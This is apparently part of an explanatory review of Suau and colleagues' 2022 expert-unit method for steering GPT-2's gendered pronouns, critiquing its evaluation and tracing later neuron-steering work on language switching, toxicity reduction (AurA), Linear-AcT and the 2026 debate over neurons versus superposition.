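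Suau and colleagues report correlations of −0.764 for "woman" and −0.098 for "man" with FUDGE, and −0.686 and 0.502 with PPLM-BoW. They count this in favour of expert units and write that they couldn't establish such a relationship for FUDGE. That is true only for "man". For "woman", the correlations of −0.806 with expert units and −0.764 with FUDGE are too close to tell apart with at most 61 occupations.

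A correlation of this kind isn't strong evidence that the model contains its own concept detector, because any method whose effect grows steadily with its strength will need more strength to overcome a larger bias. The correlation is mainly of practical interest, since the authors hope a program could one day measure a prompt's bias and choose k automatically. A linear rule based on these correlations would account for about 65% of the variation between occupations for "woman" and 42% for "man". It would do worse on single prompts, since the template matters too. For instance, only 4 of the 17 prompts about warriors needed more than 20 units.

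### What equal pronouns leave open

Until such a rule exists, the user has to find k separately for each prompt. The abstract's claim that the method "achieves gender parity for all evaluated contexts" means that each context can be balanced with its own k, not that a single setting of GPT-2 Medium treats all 61 occupations equally. Fixing the 15 units that balance a typical prompt for "woman" would leave some of the warrior prompts tilted towards "he" and push already balanced prompts towards "she". The user also has to know which pronoun a prompt favours to pick the right concept. That's manageable for a fixed list of prompts, but a model in ordinary use gets prompts that nobody has measured in advance.

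A balanced pronoun count doesn't show whom the pronouns refer to. Suau and colleagues print five continuations of "The nurse said that" with 30 units fixed for "man". One continues "he had to leave the room" and another "he was not in the mood". In both, "he" could be the nurse or someone else, such as a patient. If fixing the units for "man" often makes the model introduce a second person, the count would reach parity while the model still treated the nurse as a woman. Suau and colleagues could have checked this by reading a sample of the texts and noting whom each pronoun refers to.

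Stereotypes can also survive in the rest of the sentence. The paper gives five continuations of "The warrior desired that" with 30 units fixed for "woman". One warrior wants "the courage and strength", but another wishes to be "with her lover", and a third "may be able to bear children". The paper includes these examples to show that the text stays grammatical under strong steering, and it does. Five selected sentences can't show how common such content is, and there are no matching sentences about male warriors. But there is reason to expect it, because the units for "woman" are those that best detect sentences about women in Wikipedia. Fixing them may bring in whatever else those sentences tend to mention, including marriage and children.

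The measure also covers only two sets of pronouns. Suau and colleagues write that their choice of "man" and "woman" doesn't imply that gender is binary and that the analysis could include more categories. Vig and colleagues had the same concern about these prompts and ran additional experiments with the singular "they", which the 2022 paper doesn't address. A continuation with "they" wouldn't change Δp, so a model that always wrote "they" would count as perfectly balanced.

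## How later research used and revised the method, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, three months after the ICML talk, the blogger suzyahyah posted a critical note on Suau and colleagues' paper. The blogger liked the idea but found the notation confusing, because the same index seemed to stand for a word in one place and a sentence in another. The blogger also objected that the paper names only one closely related work, the sentiment neuron study by Radford and colleagues. The note stops at the question of how a single neuron can produce a "prediction score". That score is the neuron's highest activation in the sentence.

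Wang's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides for computational linguistics students at Heidelberg, covers the paper alongside a 2024 paper that adapts its method. The discussion questions include whether the authors should have run a structured human evaluation instead of relying on selected examples, and whether steering larger models would still require only a small share of their units. The 2024 paper has some evidence on larger models.

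### Switching the language of the output

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Kojima, Okimura and colleagues used the method to find neurons specific to one language. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages. To find the French neurons, for example, they treated the French texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative. They scored every neuron by average precision (AP), as the 2022 paper did, but made three changes.

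They averaged a neuron's activation over all tokens in a text instead of taking its maximum, because a language is present throughout a text. They then fixed each neuron at the median of these averages over the target-language texts, which is a typical level for the neuron rather than the near-peak level used by the 2022 rule.

They fixed the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the lowest AP as well as the 1,000 with the highest. The lowest-ranked neurons, which the 2022 method ignores, reliably become less active when the language is present.

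To test the intervention, Kojima and colleagues had each model write 100 texts from an empty prompt and used a language classifier to count how many were in the target language. These are the averages over six languages:

| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

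The interventions in the last column change twice as many neurons as those in the two columns before it, so some of their advantage could come from changing more neurons. But that can't explain the result for Chinese in BLOOM, where fixing the top neurons lowered the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1% and fixing the bottom ones raised it to 89%.

In Llama2-7B, the top-ranked neurons had almost no effect on their own, which is a poor result for the original ranking. Including English in the average also obscures how rarely Llama2 writes in other languages. The average over the other five languages rises from 0.8% to 25%. One possible reason is that 2,000 neurons are only 0.15% of Llama2-7B, compared with 0.9% of XGLM-564M. Another is that the training data was about 90% English, with 0.1% to 0.2% for each of the other languages.

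The same neurons had a much larger effect when the prompt already called for another language. Kojima and colleagues asked Llama2-7B to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of German outputs from 0% to 66%, and for the other four languages the share reached 58% to 77%. But when the prompt asked for German by name, fixing the French neurons produced French only 3% of the time. The intervention seems to work best when the model has no strong bias toward one output, which is consistent with Suau and colleagues needing only a few units to balance two pronouns.

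In the one exception, fixing the Chinese neurons turned 96% of the requested Japanese translations into Chinese. Kojima and colleagues suggest this happened because the two languages share many characters and, in this model, more neurons than other language pairs do.

Naming the language in the prompt also gave better translations than fixing neurons. Kojima and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. Fixing the German neurons under the vague prompt gave a BLEU of 17.7, while asking for German gave 32.8. Doing both gave 24.4, so adding the intervention made the translations worse than asking for German alone. The smaller models often changed language without translating, and XGLM tended to answer with the word "Deutsch".

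These results are the best evidence that the 2022 method works beyond GPT-2, because they come from counts over several models. But they are for a revised version of the method, and the concept tested was a language, which is unusually easy to detect because it affects nearly every token.

### Removing a concept

*Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* noted in passing that setting expert units to zero didn't remove a concept. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), a larger team that included all three of the 2022 authors, quantified this in *Whispering Experts*. They used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia to look for units that detect toxic language, then measured how toxic the models' continuations were on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set.

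They also measured each altered model's perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia texts. This is the check missing from the gender experiment.

Zeroing a few units in MPT-7B lowered toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. The team suspected that a constant output disrupts the rest of the network because the unit no longer passes on information about the context. They instead multiplied each unit's output by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5 they could change about 4,000 units, and the best setting cut toxicity 2.3-fold while raising perplexity by 0.92. Changing random units raised perplexity and left toxicity almost the same. The units that detect toxic text therefore also help produce it, at least as a group.

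The team's final method, AurA, removes the need to choose the factor or the number of units. It scores units by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A unit at chance level has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. AurA then multiplies the output of every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

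A perfect detector gets α = 0, which sets its output to zero, and a unit at chance gets α = 1, which leaves its output unchanged. One unit in the ICML slides has activations of 0.83, 1.74 and 0.98 on positive sentences and 0.12, 0.06 and 1.01 on negative ones. The positive sentence has the higher activation in 7 of the 9 positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78 and α is about 0.44. An output of 1.74 becomes 0.77, but the unit still responds more to some tokens than to others. A developer can build the factors into the model's weights, so generation needs no extra computation.

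| Model | Toxicity cut, zeroing | Toxicity cut, AurA | Perplexity: original, zeroing, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.1× | 1.3× | 29.07, 28.90, 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1× | 2.1× | 9.00, 8.99, 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0× | 1.6× | 7.39, 7.38, 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1× | 1.8× | 5.98, 6.04, 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 1.1× | 1.6× | 5.72, 5.78, 5.98 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.9× | 1.7× | 5.98, 7.92, 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7× | 2.2× | 6.24, 6.78, 6.96 |

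In five of the seven models, zeroing hardly reduced toxicity, which supports the 2022 remark. In Llama2 and Mistral it worked better than AurA, with slightly lower perplexity. Suau and colleagues still prefer AurA because it helped in every model and needs no search, whereas they had to find the best number of units to zero for each model. They add that zeroing harms other abilities. That is true of Llama2, whose average on five common-sense tests fell by about four points, but Mistral lost only 0.3, so AurA's main advantage for Mistral is that it needs no search.

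The authors point out that Mistral, like Llama2, uses a different kind of feed-forward layer, called SwiGLU. They leave the connection for future work. This matters to anyone applying the method to a newer model, because experience with GPT-2 may not carry over.

These experiments also help explain why zeroing fails in GPT-2. AurA moves units towards zero too, so zero can't simply be the wrong target. AurA changes far more units than the best zeroing runs did, which fits the idea that many units carry the same information.

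The evidence that constant outputs cause the damage is less clear. Multiplying a unit's output by 0.5 preserves some of its response to context, but it also changes the output by only half as much as zeroing does. Either difference could explain why halving does less damage.

Like the 2022 method, AurA depends on its example sentences. It roughly halved the toxicity of an instruction-tuned Falcon model when the prompt told the model to be toxic. But it failed on some prompts that asked the model to be unethical and foolish, which the researchers attributed to the toxic comments used as examples not covering those traits.

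### The 2022 intervention as a flat line

The same group then placed both of its methods in a common framework. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, describe a range of activation steering methods, which change a model's activations while it runs, as straight-line maps. A map takes a unit's incoming activation a and returns

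T(a) = ωa + β

where ω is the slope and β the intercept. Suppose a unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on general text, and 1, 3 and 5 on text about football. The methods would then change the first three values as follows:

| Method | Slope ω | Intercept β | 0, 1, 2 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | 0 | mean with the concept | 3, 3, 3 |
| Adding the difference in means | 1 | mean with the concept − mean without it | 2, 3, 4 |
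| Linear-AcT | fitted | fitted | 1, 3, 5 |

AurA, which removes concepts, has a slope of α and an intercept of zero. Linear-AcT, the new method, sorts the activations from each of the two sets of sentences, pairs them by rank, and fits a line to the pairs. This is a simple version of optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least overall movement. A strength setting λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full map.

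In their table of methods, Rodríguez and colleagues label the 2022 method for inducing a concept "Det-zero" and give the target mean as its intercept. The label is confusing because *Whispering Experts* uses it for setting units to zero, which would make the intercept zero.

A slope of zero makes the unit's output constant. Later layers receive the same value whether the last word was "goalkeeper" or "the", so they can't use that unit to detect that the text has just mentioned football. With a few dozen units this may not matter much, since thousands of others still respond to the context. With more units fixed, the lost information could help explain why GPT-2 ended up repeating "bird", although nobody has tested this. The other two maps in the table keep the differences between tokens.

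Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a scored test, which the 2022 paper lacked. They chose seven concepts (football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon) from OneSec, the dataset used in 2022. For each concept, they used 700 sentences that contained it and 700 about other things, and generated 500 sentences with Google's Gemma2-2B at several strengths. Another model, Llama3-8B-instruct, judged whether each generated sentence referred to the concept. With Linear-AcT at λ = 1, it found the concept in a median of 87% of sentences. ITI-c, an earlier method that adds a fixed vector to the activations, did about as well at a strength of 5, but its best strength varied from task to task.

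The judge checked only for the concept, so a high score doesn't guarantee sensible text. One sample for "cloud" at full strength describes Bermuda as an island "located in middle latitudes of both hemispheres".

The 2022 method doesn't appear in the results of this test or of the paper's tests on toxicity and truthfulness. The authors say they left out AurA because it only removes concepts and ActAdd because it did worse, but they don't explain why they left out their own earlier method. It would have been easy to add, since all three 2022 authors worked on the new paper, the data came from the same source, and the printed samples even use the same opening, "Once upon a time". As a result, there is still no published figure for how often the original method brings a WordNet concept into a text.

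A side experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues bears on the 2022 method's use of each unit's maximum over a sentence. When they fitted Linear-AcT to these maximums, 1.80% of Gemma2-2B's outputs were toxic and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 53.1 to 47.0. When they used the average over tokens instead, 0.70% of outputs were toxic and the MMLU score was 51.9. Kojima and colleagues had also switched to averages. The maximum may still work for detecting a concept that appears in a single word, but it seems to be a poor way to choose the value a unit should have at every token.

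### Are single neurons the right target?

All these revisions still work on one activation at a time. That approach was already in dispute in 2022, when Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov warned in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information a neuron encodes isn't necessarily information that the model uses. A unit that detects a concept may therefore not help produce it. Suau and colleagues' comparison of differently ranked groups of units addresses this problem, but only for two pronouns.

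A broader objection is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so fixing a unit for "football" could also bring in whatever else that unit responds to. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

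However, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* that most neurons specialise in a certain function, and that disturbing a group of neurons with the same function significantly affects that function.

The case for using neurons became much stronger with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital, small sets of neurons handled single steps, and steering them changed the answer. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by using gradients to estimate their effect on the output, so they don't need the 2022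 paper's assumption that neurons that are good at detecting a concept are also good at controlling it.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two jobs, one for each sign, and still count as clean. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds.

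The essay got a mixed reception. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Two months before the essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had restated the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

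Goodfire's follow-up technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. But inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. The post reports a test of how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. If steering follows the same pattern, a large model will need more than a few dozen units, though these may still be a small percentage of the total.

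The work closest to the 2022 method comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John, so a search based only on activations could easily miss what it does. The neuron also adds the name through its negative activations, which the 2022 ranking would overlook.

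Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This is consistent with the trouble Suau and colleagues had removing concepts by silencing a few neurons.

This evidence supports only part of the 2022 premise. The 2026 studies define a neuron as a hidden unit of the feed-forward part, which covers 4D of the 9D outputs per block that Suau and colleagues rank. The 2020 paper found that this layer had good detectors for the most concepts, so it is probably the best place to look. Neither Arora and colleagues' abstract nor Shone and Dunlap's summaries mention the 2022 paper, and both groups choose their neurons differently from Suau and colleagues.

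In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both what activates them and what effects they have, and used them for steering. Steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no labelled sentences. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
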